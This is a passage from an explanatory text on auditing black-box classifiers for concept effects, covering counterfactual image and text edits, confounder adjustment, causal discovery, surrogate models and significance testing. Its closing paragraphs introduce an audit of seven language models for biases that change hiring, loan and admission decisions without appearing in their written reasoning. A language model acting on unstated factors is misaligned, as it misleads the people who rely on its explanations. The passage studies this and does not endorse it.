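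In *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction*, Rasal, Kori and colleagues (2025) try to keep those details by using diffusion without random draws, so that the noisy image still encodes the layout of the original. They also store high-level appearance, such as facial structure, in a second code that stays fixed while the model redraws the image.

This helped, but a trade-off remained. A setting called *guidance* controls how strongly the new concept values influence the drawing. When Rasal and colleagues added or removed glasses, raising the guidance from none to 3 increased the judge's F1 score from 0.933 to 0.977, but it also increased the pixel error from redrawing a portrait without any change from 0.007 to 0.174.

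Their comparison on handwritten digits shows the same trade-off between types of generator. After an instruction to change the digit, a judge recognised the new one in 99.8% of images from a strongly guided diffusion model and 95.3% of those from a hierarchical VAE. But the diffusion model's error when redrawing a digit unchanged was 2.17, compared with 0.008 for the hierarchical VAE. The objection from 2024 is therefore too strong as a claim about all diffusion models, but making them follow instructions does have the drawback it describes.

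Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, edit an image's representation instead. They encode the image with a *foundation model*, a large network trained on a broad collection of images, and move the representation along one direction from a list called a dictionary. A diffusion model then draws the corresponding image. The edit takes a single calculation, which makes the method up to 2,000 times faster than the search methods they compare it with. An auditor can use it on a black box because the foundation model is separate from the classifier under audit. But the method has no causal graph, so an auditor who wants a total effect must also change the concepts that depend on the edited one.

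The directions can come from labelled concepts or from a dictionary learned without labels. The names of directions learned without labels can be misleading. For example, software named one direction "tracks", but the edited images showed that it represented a central view down a receding railway track rather than rails anywhere in the picture.

### Rewriting text

The auditor of a text classifier can ask a language model to rewrite the input to change one concept. Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, tested this on restaurant reviews. In one of their illustrations, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" becomes the same sentence with a friendly waiter.

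The prompt specifies the concept to change and the concepts to hold fixed, which the auditor identifies from the causal graph. *Confounders*, concepts that influence both the changed concept and the outcome, must stay fixed. Mediators stay fixed only if the auditor wants the direct effect.

The alternative is *matching*, which means finding an existing text that has the new concept value and otherwise resembles the original. A match for the lobster review might praise a cozy atmosphere, the pizza and the service. It has the same values for food, service and ambiance as the rewritten review, but the dish and wording differ, which may also affect the classifier's output. To find closer matches, Gat and colleagues trained a text encoder to place each review near its rewritten versions and near reviews with the same values for the other concepts, but away from versions in which the wrong concept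 had changed.

They compared both approaches with human-written edits from the CEBaB benchmark. The test covered 24 changes to the food, service, ambiance or noise in a review, and five language models that predict its star rating. The error in the table is the average distance between the effect a method estimates and the effect of the human edit.

| Method | One text per review | Average over ten texts |
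|---|---|---|
| Small model trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| ChatGPT, shown three examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| ChatGPT, no examples | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Matching with the trained encoder | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Random review with the same other concepts | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Random review with the new concept value | 0.66 | 0.54 |

Rewriting was clearly more accurate than matching, and a small model trained on human edits did slightly better than ChatGPT. Matching is up to 1,000 times faster, and after training, the auditor doesn't have to send private texts to an outside company. The accuracy of matching depends heavily on which texts are available. When Gat and colleagues added the human edits to the candidates, the matching error fell to 0.09, so the encoder could find a good match if one existed.

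Some texts can't be sensibly rewritten to change only one concept. If an application describes a career in a women's football team, changing the applicant's gender means changing the career or writing something implausible. *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations* (Lemberger and Saillenfest, 2024) avoids this problem by editing the list of numbers with which a network represents the text. The method replaces the part from which a linear model could predict the concept with the value expected for a text with the new concept. This requires a classifier that accepts such representations as input, but a black box usually accepts only text.

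### The smallest change that flips a decision

Many papers use "counterfactual explanation" for something else, namely the smallest change to an input that flips the decision. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, write the search as

minimise d(x, x̃) subject to f(x̃) < 0 and x̃ ∈ M,

where x is the original image, x̃ the changed one, d a distance between them and M the set of realistic images. The classifier's output f is positive for the original, so a negative value means that the decision has flipped.

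In a causal audit, the auditor chooses a concept to change and observes whether the decision changes, whereas this search looks for any change to the input that alters the decision. A successful search therefore provides little evidence about how often a particular concept affects decisions. The search also doesn't update other concepts that depend on the ones it changes, unless someone adds a causal model.

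Such a search can still suggest concepts to test. For a classifier of blond hair, one search flipped the decision by darkening the hair and another by adding a beard. The beard suggests that the classifier uses gender, so the auditor can add gender to the vocabulary and test it by intervention.

The smallest change that flips a classifier's decision may also mean nothing to a person. Image classifiers are vulnerable to *adversarial examples*, in which tiny changes to many pixels flip the decision while the picture looks the same. Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* that such an image can meet the requirements for both a flipped decision and a small change. Their method builds a layer of named concepts into the diffusion model, so a user can switch concepts on or off while the search keeps the rest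 of the image close to the original.

Restricting the search to realistic images is not always enough. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues give the example of a portrait on the border between "smiling" and "serious", where a combination of faint changes to unrelated pixels could change the decision. They would prefer a clear change to the mouth, even if it is larger. They also consider a poor-quality image more valuable than a beautiful one if only the poor-quality image shows what the classifier uses.

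*Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (Bender and Morik, 2026) describes an earlier version of the dictionary method and a test for adversarial flips. The test uses a second classifier, trained from scratch to imitate the first. An edit counts as successful only if it flips both classifiers' predictions, since pixel noise tailored to one network is less likely to fool another. For a classifier of synthetic images of squares, three established search methods succeeded with 0%, 6% and 6.5% of their edits, and a fourth, designed to avoid adversarial changes, succeeded with 36%. The dictionary method succeeded with 17.5%, but it produced about 64 images per second, while the fourth method needed about 50 seconds per image.

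### When the edit changes something else

A generator trained on data in which concepts occur together may also change them together. When Rasal and colleagues edited portraits to add or remove a smile, some of the people also lost their hair or glasses. An auditor who submitted these portraits to a classifier would have attributed the effect of baldness to smiling. Rasal and colleagues reduced the problem by giving the generator four more labels (male, wearing lipstick, bald and wearing a hat) and holding them fixed during the edit.

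A generator's unintended changes can be larger than its error on the intended one. *Evaluation of 3D Counterfactual Brain MRI Generation* changed the volume of one brain region at a time. For four of the regions, every generator had a larger error on the attributes it should have preserved than on the volume it should have changed.

Two correlated concepts can also merge under one name, like the ruler and the ink in the previous section. Bjøru and colleagues warn that this may happen to age and gray hair if "young" is the only concept in the vocabulary. Adding gray hair pushes the generator to separate the two, because its training then checks each one. An auditor who finds a suspicious side effect should therefore label it and add it to the vocabulary.

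Labels help less if the data contain almost no examples of one concept without the other. Bender and Morik trained classifiers of blond hair on portraits in which hair colour and gender went together in 98% of cases. The same portraits would give a generator very few blond men to learn from. It might make a man's face more feminine whenever it lightened his hair, and the auditor would then mistake the classifier's response to gender for a response to hair colour. Bender, Kunz and colleagues describe such entangled edits in earlier methods that move an image directly towards the classifier's decision boundary.

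This matters because auditors often have no other data. Goyal and colleagues trained their generator, a VAE, on the classifier's own training images and gave it both the class and the concept as labels. In one experiment, they pasted the same object into 99% of the photographs of bathrooms and 1% of the photographs of showers. The object's true effect on the classifier was 0.61, and the VAE's estimates were 0.54 and 0.57, depending on which images they compared. So skewed data don't always ruin the estimate, but the object always had the same size and position, so it was much easier to separate from the scene than gender is from a face. Where possible, the auditor should train the generator on other data in which the suspected concepts are less correlated.

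Generators also have trouble with rare values. In Melistas and colleagues' experiment, the F1 score for baldness was only 0.02 after the best generator changed a person's age. They attribute this to the small number of bald people in the data, which may have weakened the classifier that scored the images as well as the generator. *Robust image representations with counterfactual contrastive learning* (2024) edited mammograms to look as if they came from a different scanner. For the rarest scanner, further training guided by classifiers made the edits 60% more effective.

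Generated images of a rare concept value can be poor, and their flaws alone can change the classifier's output. Bjøru and colleagues concede that this may have helped change the classification of the man in their example from young to old. The images with gray hair were of lower quality, presumably because gray hair is rare in CelebA, so blotchy skin or strange textures may account for part of the effect.

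### Checking the edits

If the auditor compares the original photograph with the edited one, the difference in the classifier's output includes the effect of the redrawing itself. It is better to compare two redrawn versions, one with the old concept value and one with the new. The effects of defects that appear in both versions then largely cancel out.

In Goyal and colleagues' bar images, colour had a true effect of 0.39 on one network. Comparing two generated images gave an estimate of 0.44, but comparing an original with a generated image gave 0.04, which would have led an auditor to clear a network that relied heavily on colour. On the photographs of bathrooms and showers, the two comparisons differed by at most about 0.06, so the size of the problem depends on the images and the generator. Generating both images doesn't remove defects that appear only with the concept's new value, such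 as badly drawn gray hair.

Goyal and colleagues also propose two tests of the whole procedure. The first is to make a change that must affect the classifier's output. If a classifier recognises bicycles reasonably well, adding a bicycle to a photograph should strongly increase its output for "bicycle". Bjøru and colleagues' generator passes this test, since changing people from young to old nearly always changed the prediction to old.

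A generator that barely edits the image would fail this test, although it might score very well on preserving the original. In Rasal and colleagues' comparison, an earlier diffusion method preserved handwritten digits best, but a judge recognised the requested digit in only 17% of its images. Such a generator would make every concept seem to have little effect on the classifier.

For the second test, Goyal and colleagues suggest adding a meaningless concept to each image with probability 1/2 and estimating its effect in the usual way. The effect should be zero, so an estimate far from zero means that something in the procedure other than the concept changes the classifier's output. An estimate near zero is weaker evidence, because a random concept isn't correlated with anything and so can't show whether the generator confuses correlated concepts. Goyal and colleagues stress that failing either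 test suggests an estimate is substantially wrong, but passing both doesn't prove it correct.

The auditor needs a judge to catch side effects in individual edits. When Gat and colleagues prepared rewritten reviews for training their encoder, they used a classifier for each concept to discard any review in which a concept that should have stayed fixed had changed. Arcuschin and colleagues used a language-model judge for the same purpose in their audit. Bender, Kunz and colleagues count a flipped decision only if the intended component has measurably changed in the finished image.

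A judge can make the same mistakes as the generator. If the judge learned to recognise blond hair from portraits in which nearly all blond people were women, it may accept a feminised face as a successful change of hair colour. The auditor should train the judges on other data if possible, and shouldn't reuse the classifiers that guided the generator's training, because the generator was trained to satisfy them. A person should also check a sample of the edits, especially those that flipped the decision.

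## Estimating effects without editing inputs

An auditor may have no generator that makes trustworthy edits, or may be unable to submit new inputs because the classifier's owner provides only a file of past decisions. If the past inputs have concept labels, the auditor can still estimate a concept's effect by comparing the decisions on inputs that have the concept with the decisions on inputs that don't. As with the bicycles in street scenes, the two groups usually differ in other ways, and the auditor has to correct for those differences.

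### Adjusting for confounders

Suppose an auditor has 1,000 photographs of moles and a classifier's decision on each. In this invented example, doctors tend to place a ruler next to large moles. The table shows how many photographs of each kind the classifier labelled malignant.

| | With ruler | Without ruler | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large moles | 260 of 400 (65%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 5 points |
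| Small moles | 15 of 100 (15%) | 40 of 400 (10%) | 5 points |
| All moles | 275 of 500 (55%) | 100 of 500 (20%) | 35 points |

The classifier labels photographs with rulers malignant 35 percentage points more often than photographs without them, but only 5 points more often when the moles are the same size. The other 30 points arise because most photographs with rulers show large moles, which the classifier labels malignant more often with or without a ruler.

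The *backdoor adjustment* corrects for this by comparing inputs with the same confounder values and then averaging over all inputs. For a classifier f and an image I, the formula is

E[f(I) | do(C = c)] = Σ E[f(I) | C = c, V = v] · P(V = v),

where V stands for the confounders and the sum runs over every combination v of their values. Half of the moles are large, so the classifier would label 0.5 × 65% + 0.5 × 15% = 40% of the photographs malignant if all of them had rulers, and 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 10% = 35% if none did. The estimated effect is 5 points. Goyal and colleagues write the formula with all the other concepts in place of V. An auditor who wants the total effect should leave out the mediators.

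With many confounders, most combinations of values contain only a few inputs. *Stress-Testing Causal Claims via Cardinality Repairs* (2025) names two standard solutions, linear regression and *inverse propensity weighting*. Inverse propensity weighting gives more weight to inputs whose concept value was unlikely. A ruler appears in 20% of the photographs of small moles and 80% of those of large moles, so each small mole with a ruler counts 1/0.2 = 5 times and each large mole with a ruler counts 1/0.8 = 1.25 times. The weighted total is 15 × 5 + 260 × 1.25 = 400 malignant labels per 1,000 photographs, the same 40%.

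Neither solution helps if some combinations are missing. If no small mole had been photographed with a ruler, the data would contain no information about how the classifier treats photographs of small moles with rulers. In the portraits where hair colour and gender went together in 98% of cases, the estimate would depend largely on the few exceptions.

The adjustment also assumes that V includes every common cause of the concept and of anything else in the input that affects the classifier. If doctors also prefer to photograph dark moles with a ruler, and the classifier responds to darkness, the remaining 5 points may be entirely due to darkness. Collecting more photographs would not reveal the mistake. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can guarantee a complete set of confounders, but believe adjusting for some is usually better than adjusting for none.

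### Necessity and sufficiency in tables

The backdoor adjustment gives an average effect, but an auditor may also want to know how many actual decisions depended on a concept. *Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals* (Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi, 2021) estimates this with LEWIS, the method for tabular data described in the previous section. LEWIS needs only a causal graph and past decisions rather than a fully specified causal model.

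LEWIS computes two main scores. The *necessity score* is the probability that an input with the concept and a positive decision would have received a negative decision without the concept. The *sufficiency score* is the probability that an input without the concept and with a negative decision would have received a positive decision if the concept were added.

We can apply the same calculation to the moles, counting "malignant" as the positive decision. Of the photographs without a ruler, 20% show large moles. Adding a ruler to all of them would raise the share labelled malignant from 20% to 25% (0.2 × 65% + 0.8 × 15%). The extra 5 points must come from the 80% that the classifier labelled benign, so the sufficiency score is 5/80, or about 6%. Removing the rulers from the other photographs would lower their malignant share from 55% to 50%, so the necessity score is 5/55, or about 9%.

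These calculations assume *monotonicity*, meaning that adding a ruler never changes a decision from malignant to benign. Without this assumption, the data give only a range for the share of decisions that adding rulers would change to malignant. Among large moles, the share is at most 40%, because the classifier would label only 40% benign without a ruler. Among small moles, it is at most 15%, the share that the classifier would label malignant with a ruler. Overall, the range is 5% to 27.5%. At the upper limit, adding rulers would also change 22.5% of decisions to benign, so the average effect would still be 5 points.

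Galhotra and colleagues tested the assumption on synthetic loan data, for which they could calculate the true scores. The estimates stayed within 5% of the true scores as long as raising an applicant's value would have reversed fewer than a quarter of the positive decisions. In the same data, age and sex affected the decision only through other columns, such as savings. SHAP, a popular method that divides a prediction among the input columns, gave age and sex scores close to zero, while LEWIS recovered their influence.

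If the auditor supplies no graph, LEWIS assumes there are no confounders. For the moles, this would raise the sufficiency score from 6% to 35/80, or 44%. *Counterfactual Explanations of Black-box Machine Learning Models using Causal Discovery* (2024) describes the assumption as likely to be wrong, and combines LEWIS with a learned graph to explain credit ratings.

### Learning a graph that allows for hidden causes

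Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, don't assume that the auditor has labelled every common cause. They learn a graph over the concepts and the classifier's predictions with an algorithm called FCI (fast causal inference). FCI first removes links in the same way as the PC algorithm, then uses the remaining pattern of correlations to work out what each link can mean. The only background knowledge Sani and colleagues add is that a prediction can't cause a concept. Three kinds of link can then connect a concept to the prediction:

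- concept → prediction: the concept is a cause of the prediction.
- concept ↔ prediction: the two share an unlabelled common cause, and the concept is not a cause of the prediction.
- concept ∘→ prediction: the concept is a cause, or there is a hidden common cause, or both.

Sani and colleagues first tried this on 5,000 artificial images of bars, circles and rectangles. The label depended only on vertical bars and circles, but circles and horizontal bars both made rectangles more likely. A neural network learned to predict the label with 81% accuracy. They then left circles out of the vocabulary, as an auditor might do by mistake. Rectangles correlated with the network's output because both depended on circles. FCI still correctly identified vertical bars as a possible cause and connected rectangles to the output only through a hidden common cause.

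Horizontal bars make rectangles more likely, so if rectangles affected the output, horizontal bars would normally correlate with the output among images with the same vertical bars. They don't, which suggests that rectangles don't affect the output. This inference assumes *faithfulness*, meaning that no two effects exactly cancel out.

The example also shows that adjusting for more concepts can make an estimate worse. Among images with a rectangle, those without a horizontal bar are more likely to contain a circle. An auditor who adjusted for rectangles would therefore wrongly find that horizontal bars have an effect.

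Sani and colleagues also audited two networks trained on real images. One sorted birds into nine groups with 87% accuracy, and the other detected pneumonia in chest X-rays with 75% accuracy. They combined the 312 bird labels into 26 concepts, because otherwise many combinations would have been rare or absent. To see which links were stable, they repeated the analysis on 50 random resamples of the bird data and 100 of the X-ray data. The possible causes found most consistently were wing shape, wing pattern and tail shape for the bird network, and collapsed lung tissue, infiltration and fluid around the lung for the pneumonia network.

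The plausibility of these results is weak evidence in an audit, since a biased classifier may rely on something implausible. The X-ray study used only 239 images, and nobody knows the true causes of either network's predictions. *A Causal Argumentation Method for Explainability of Machine Learning Models* (2026), which also uses FCI, treats its links as hypotheses rather than confirmed causes. The way the auditor groups concept values can also change the graph, so *Causal Discovery for Explainable AI* (2026) runs FCI on two encodings of the same data and merges the results.

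FCI doesn't estimate the size of an effect. If it marks every link ∘→, the auditor has learned little. Even when FCI finds evidence of a hidden cause, it doesn't identify what that cause is. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) treats identifying the hidden cause as a separate problem that requires additional information.

### Imitating the classifier

Moreira and colleagues estimate effects for individual inputs with DiConStruct, which is a *surrogate*, a readable model that learns to imitate the black box. The auditor supplies the concepts, their labels, the black box's scores and a causal graph. The surrogate then processes each input in three steps:

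1. A neural network predicts one background variable u for each concept. It represents everything that affects the concept apart from its direct causes in the graph.
2. The surrogate works through the graph from causes to effects and calculates the probability of each concept.
3. It calculates the black box's score from the concepts that have arrows to it. The score has no background variable of its own, so the concepts must account for all of it.

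In the simpler, "global" version, the probability of concept k is

ĉₖ = σ(bₖ + σ⁻¹(uₖ) + Σ wⱼₖ σ⁻¹(ĉⱼ)),

where the sum runs over the direct causes j of concept k. The function σ⁻¹ converts a probability p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and σ converts log-odds back to a probability. Training sets the weights w and the constants b by minimising the sum of three losses:

- The *distillation loss* measures how far the surrogate's score is from the black box's score.
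- The *concept loss* measures how far the predicted concepts are from their labels.
- The *independence loss* measures how strongly the background variables depend on one another.

For the third loss, another network is trained to distinguish the real sets of background variables from sets with values shuffled between inputs. If it can't, the variables are independent. Dependence would suggest that the graph is missing a common cause. Two adjustable weights scale the concept and independence losses relative to the distillation loss.

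To measure how much a concept contributed to one decision, the auditor sets it to 1 or 0 in the surrogate, keeps the other concepts fixed and recalculates the score. The change in the score is the concept's *attribution*. Suppose the surrogate gives a transaction a fraud score of 0.20 and a 0.50 probability of a suspicious device, and the arrow from device to fraud has a weight of 0.5. The log-odds of 1 are infinite, so Moreira and colleagues use a high value from the training data, say 0.95. This raises the log-odds of a suspicious device from 0 to 2.94 and the log-odds of fraud from −1.39 to −1.39 + 0.5 × 2.94 = 0.09. The score rises to 0.52, so the attribution is 0.32. This is a direct effect because the other concepts stay fixed, although Moreira and colleagues call it a total effect.

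They tested DiConStruct on a network that recognises warblers among 11,788 bird photographs, and on two classifiers that detect fraud in online shopping. The bird surrogate used seven concepts, such as bill length and eye colour, and the fraud surrogates used the six described earlier. Analysts labelled 2,643 transactions by hand, and a model trained on some of them labelled the rest.

*Fidelity* is 100% minus the average absolute difference between the surrogate's score and the black box's. The table shows the global version's fidelity on test data, without the independence loss, for graphs from three discovery algorithms and for a trivial graph with no arrows between concepts.

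| Causal graph | Birds | Fraud, neural network | Fraud, decision trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC | 92.8% | 96.1% | 92.5% |
| ICA-LiNGAM | 93.9% | 96.4% | 92.0% |
| NO TEARS | 94.3% | 96.6% | 92.2% |
| No arrows between concepts | 93.8% | 96.4% | 92.2% |

The trivial graph did about as well as the learned ones, so high fidelity does not show that the arrows between concepts are right. The percentages are also less impressive than they look, because only about 13% of the birds are warblers. If the network's average score is similar, a surrogate that always outputs 0 would have a fidelity of about 87%.

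A "local" version, which calculates different weights for each input, reached about 99% fidelity for the birds and both fraud classifiers. Moreira and colleagues attribute the improvement to the black box's own score, which this version receives as an input. It can partly copy the answer instead of deriving it from the concepts, so its fidelity is poor evidence that the explanation is right. An ordinary network that imitated the black box without using the concepts or the black box's score reached 96.3% for the birds and 97.9% for the neural fraud classifier.

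### How an imitation can create or hide bias

An effect estimated in a surrogate may not hold in the black box it imitates. Moreira and colleagues compared two surrogates of the same fraud classifier, both with the trivial graph and more than 90% fidelity. In one, each concept's attributions were close to a single value for all transactions, while in the other they were spread between −1 and 1. An auditor could therefore reach different conclusions about the same decision depending on which surrogate training produced.

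A surrogate can also hide a difference between groups. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves that the gap between two groups' average scores in the surrogate equals the gap in the black box plus the difference between the surrogate's average errors for the two groups. Suppose a lender's classifier gives men an average score of 0.58 and women 0.50. A surrogate that scores every man 0.04 too low and every woman 0.04 too high has a fidelity of 96%, but it shows no gap because both groups average 0.54.

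Balagopalan and colleagues tested common explanation methods on four datasets from finance, healthcare, law-school admissions and criminal justice, and found that fidelity was up to 21% lower for a disadvantaged group than on average. The auditor should therefore report fidelity separately for each group. The auditor should also report each group's average signed error, because two groups with the same fidelity can have errors in opposite directions, as in the lending example.

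Incomplete concepts and wrong assumptions can also create an apparent bias. In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) examined COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica had approximated the score with a regression and concluded that Black defendants got higher scores even after accounting for criminal history. That regression assumed a straight-line relationship between age and the score. Rudin and colleagues found evidence that the relationship was curved, and after subtracting it, they found that COMPAS did not necessarily depend on race.

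That doesn't clear COMPAS, because Rudin and colleagues couldn't check their reconstruction against the real formula. The score uses 137 questionnaire items, many of them missing from the public data. Galhotra and colleagues had the same problem when they applied LEWIS to COMPAS scores. They found that additional past crimes hurt Black defendants more than white ones, and took this as confirmation of bias. But their data had only seven attributes, so differences in the missing answers could explain part of the result.

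De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025), in *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*, avoid imitation by building a causal graph of concepts into the classifier itself. A developer can do this, but an outsider auditing an existing black box cannot.

### When to use recorded data

Recorded data may be the only option if the auditor can't query the classifier. Recorded data are also preferable when edits fail the checks in the previous section, provided that the auditor has labels for the main confounders and enough inputs with and without the concept in each group. Edits may fail these checks for rare values or medical findings that a generator can't draw realistically.

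Editing is better if the auditor can query the classifier and change the concept reliably, as with a name in an application. It keeps the rest of the input fixed without requiring a label for every part. For the restaurant reviews, rewriting was clearly more accurate than matching.

Researchers who have real pairs of inputs may not need to use a generator or adjust for confounders. Sani and colleagues describe a study of a commercial skin-cancer classifier in which researchers compared images of the same lesions with and without violet highlighting and saw that the highlighting changed the classifier's output.

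An auditor can also use recorded data to choose concepts, then test the most suspicious ones on a small set of careful edits or real pairs. In the mole example, an auditor without labels for size would estimate from the records that rulers have a 35-point effect. Photographing a few hundred similar moles both with and without a ruler would give an estimate close to 5 points. The difference between the two estimates would be a reason to look for a missing confounder.

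## Measuring an effect and testing whether it is real

Edited inputs or real pairs give the auditor two outputs for each case, one with the concept and one without. The auditor then has to summarise the differences and check whether chance could explain them. The same outputs can make an effect look negligible or overwhelming, depending on how they are summarised.

### Flips, scores and subgroups

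Suppose an auditor takes 1,000 loan applications that lack some concept, adds it to each, and submits both versions. In this invented example, the classifier decides as follows:

| | Approved with the concept | Rejected with the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Approved without the concept | 400 | 30 |
| Rejected without the concept | 60 | 510 |

The *net flip rate* is the share of decisions that the concept changes from no to yes, minus the share that it changes from yes to no. Here it is 60/1,000 − 30/1,000 = 0.03. This equals the difference between the approval rates with and without the concept (46% and 43%), so it is the concept effect for a classifier that outputs only yes or no. The net flip rate is the right measure of how much a concept changes a group's approval rate, but it doesn't show how many people the concept affects. The concept changed the decisions for 90 applicants, and if 45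 had flipped each way, the net flip rate would have been zero. The auditor should therefore report the number of flips in each direction.

A rejected applicant will care more about the *probability of sufficiency*, which is another name for the sufficiency score from the previous section. The classifier rejected 570 applications without the concept and approved 60 of those once it was added, so the probability is 60/570, or about 0.11. Because the auditor has both decisions for every application, the auditor doesn't need the monotonicity assumption that estimates from past decisions require. If adding the concept may change other concepts too, each application contributes a probability between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no.

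The probability of sufficiency depends heavily on how many inputs got the original decision. If the classifier had rejected only 60 applications when the concept was absent and approved all 60 when it was present, the probability would be 1. If another 30 applications had flipped from approval to rejection, the net flip rate would still be 0.03.

If the auditor can see the classifier's scores, they can also calculate the mean change in score. Suppose the lender approves every application that scores at least 0.50, and a concept lowers every score by 0.04. Only applicants who would otherwise score between 0.50 and 0.54 lose their loans, and there may be none in the sample. The auditor can still detect the effect from the mean change, and it could lead to many rejections if the lender later moved the threshold to where more applicants score. But the auditor can't tell from a mean change of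 −0.04 how many decisions change at the current threshold.

The auditor can calculate each measure separately for subgroups, and should do so if the concept might matter more for some people than for others. An effect that favours one group and harms another can average out to zero.

### Could it be chance?

In the example, 60 decisions flipped to yes and 30 to no. If the concept had no tendency to help or hurt, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. McNemar's test measures how far the flips depart from an even split:

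(60 − 30)² / (60 + 30) = 900/90 = 10.

A value at least this large has a probability of about 0.0016 if flips in both directions are equally likely. The 910 pairs with unchanged decisions don't enter the formula. The same net flip rate is much stronger evidence when there are fewer flips in total. With 30 flips to yes and none to no, the statistic would be 30. With 265 flips to yes and 235 to no, it would be 1.8, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven 18% of the time.

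An auditor who ignored the pairing would lose most of this evidence. Comparing 46% of 1,000 applications with 43% of another 1,000 gives a p-value of about 0.18, because two random samples of applicants could easily differ by that much. The 95% confidence interval for the effect is −1.4 to 7.4 percentage points without the pairing and 1.1 to 4.9 points with it.

A p-value of 0.0016 is convincing for a single concept, but audits usually test many. If an auditor tests 40 concepts that have no effect and accepts any p-value below 0.05, two will pass on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 87%. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/40 = 0.00125. The example's p-value is slightly above this, so the auditor can't report the effect as established, but shouldn't rule it out either. A good next step is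 to test this one concept on new applications, where the ordinary threshold of 0.05 applies.

It is better to work out in advance how many pairs the audit needs. The smallest net flip rate that a test will detect 80% of the time is roughly

(z + 0.84) × √(d/n),

where n is the number of pairs, d is the share of pairs that flip in either direction, and z depends on the threshold (1.96 for 0.05 and 3.23 for 0.00125). In the example, d is 0.09, so detecting an effect of 0.03 at the corrected threshold takes about 1,660 pairs.

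Subgroups need their own tests. Suppose half of the 1,000 applicants are men, 45 men flip to yes and 15 to no, and 15 women flip each way. The net flip rate is 0.06 for men and 0 for women. McNemar's statistic for the men is 900/60 = 15, with a p-value of about 0.0001. If the auditor had planned to test all 40 concepts in both groups, the threshold would be 0.05/80 = 0.000625, and the men's result would still be significant. An auditor who tried many ways of dividing the applicants and reported only the best one would need to include all of them in the number of tests.

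To show that an effect differs between men and women, the auditor has to test the difference directly. A significant result for men and a non-significant one for women isn't enough, because the women's estimate may just be less precise. Here the difference is 0.06 with a standard error of 0.019, which gives a p-value of about 0.0014.

Some classifiers, often including language models, answer partly at random, which adds flips unrelated to the concept. These flips go in both directions equally often, so they don't create a net effect, but they make a real one harder to detect. They also inflate the probability of sufficiency, since some rejected applications would pass on a second try without any edit. The auditor can measure how often random flips occur by submitting a sample of unedited inputs twice.

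### Gray hair, eyebrows and makeup

Bjøru and colleagues used the probability of sufficiency to explain their two face classifiers. For the age classifier, they added gray hair to 1,505 test portraits that had no gray hair and that the classifier had labelled young.

| Portraits | Number | Share that the classifier relabelled old |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,505 | 0.318 |
| Men | 519 | 0.580 |
| Women | 986 | 0.181 |
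| Men with glasses | 43 | 0.814 |
| Women with glasses | 15 | 0.400 |

Adding glasses changed only 0.2% of "young" labels to "old", and removing makeup changed none. Gray hair is therefore one of the classifier's main signs of age, and it affects the label far more for men. The overall figure of 0.318 is partly due to the sample having almost twice as many women as men, and with equal numbers it would be 0.38. The figure for women with glasses is based on six out of 15 people, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.20 to 0.64.

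The gap between men and women could arise even if gray hair changes their scores equally. If the classifier is less sure that the men are young, the same change in score will push more of them over the threshold. Mean changes in score would help to separate this explanation from a larger effect on men's scores, but Bjøru and colleagues report only flips. The generator may also have drawn gray hair differently on men and women, because it had far more gray-haired men than gray-haired women to learn from.

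Bjøru and colleagues acknowledge that the gray-haired images were of poor quality, which may also have contributed to the flips. Chance is not a plausible explanation for almost 480 flips, but a significance test can't rule out image quality, because a flaw that appears whenever the generator produces gray hair would give an equally significant result.

The table compares the probability of sufficiency with TCAV scores for a second classifier, which labels faces attractive or not. The results are for young people whom the classifier labelled not attractive.

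| Change | TCAV, women | Sufficiency, women | TCAV, men | Sufficiency, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add arched eyebrows | 0.995 | 0.034 | 0.977 | 0.003 |
| Remove arched eyebrows | 0.011 | 0.085 | 0.011 | 0.214 |
| Remove a big nose | 0.745 | 0.574 | 0.714 | 0.147 |
| Add a pointy nose | 0.660 | 0.350 | 0.646 | 0.306 |

Some disagreement between TCAV and the share of decisions flipped is unavoidable, because TCAV counts how often a concept raises the score, and a concept could raise nearly every score but flip few decisions. But that doesn't explain why removing arched eyebrows flipped more decisions to "attractive" than adding them did. Bjøru and colleagues suggest that TCAV's direction for arched eyebrows also captures concepts that appear with them in the photographs, whereas the generator changes only the eyebrows. TCAV also shows almost no difference between men and women for big noses,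 although removing that feature flipped 57% of decisions for women and 15% for men.

The earlier estimates for makeup differed because only one included its effects on other features. In the causal graph, makeup also affects whether a person appears to have a pointy nose or arched eyebrows. With those effects included, the probability that makeup would change a young woman's label to "attractive" was 0.410. When Bjøru and colleagues treated the concepts as independent, the nose and eyebrows stayed as they were, and the probability fell to 0.353.

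The interval of 0.401 to 0.442 from the partially specified model leaves out sampling error, so it is not a confidence interval. Testing more portraits of the same kind would not shrink it. A full report of the effect would need both this interval and a confidence interval.

### An automated audit of seven language models

Arcuschin and colleagues automated the whole process, from proposing concepts to testing their effects. They audited Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, QwQ-32B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma 3 (12B and 27B). These models all date from 2025, so the results may not hold for newer ones. Each model had to accept or reject 1,336 candidates for a software engineering job, 2,500 loan applicants and 1,500 university applicants, and write out its reasoning before each decision.

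The audit looked for *unverbalized biases*, meaning concepts that change a model's decisions without appearing as reasons in its written reasoning. After a language model had proposed the concepts and a judge had discarded those with unclean edits, the audit of each model took four steps:

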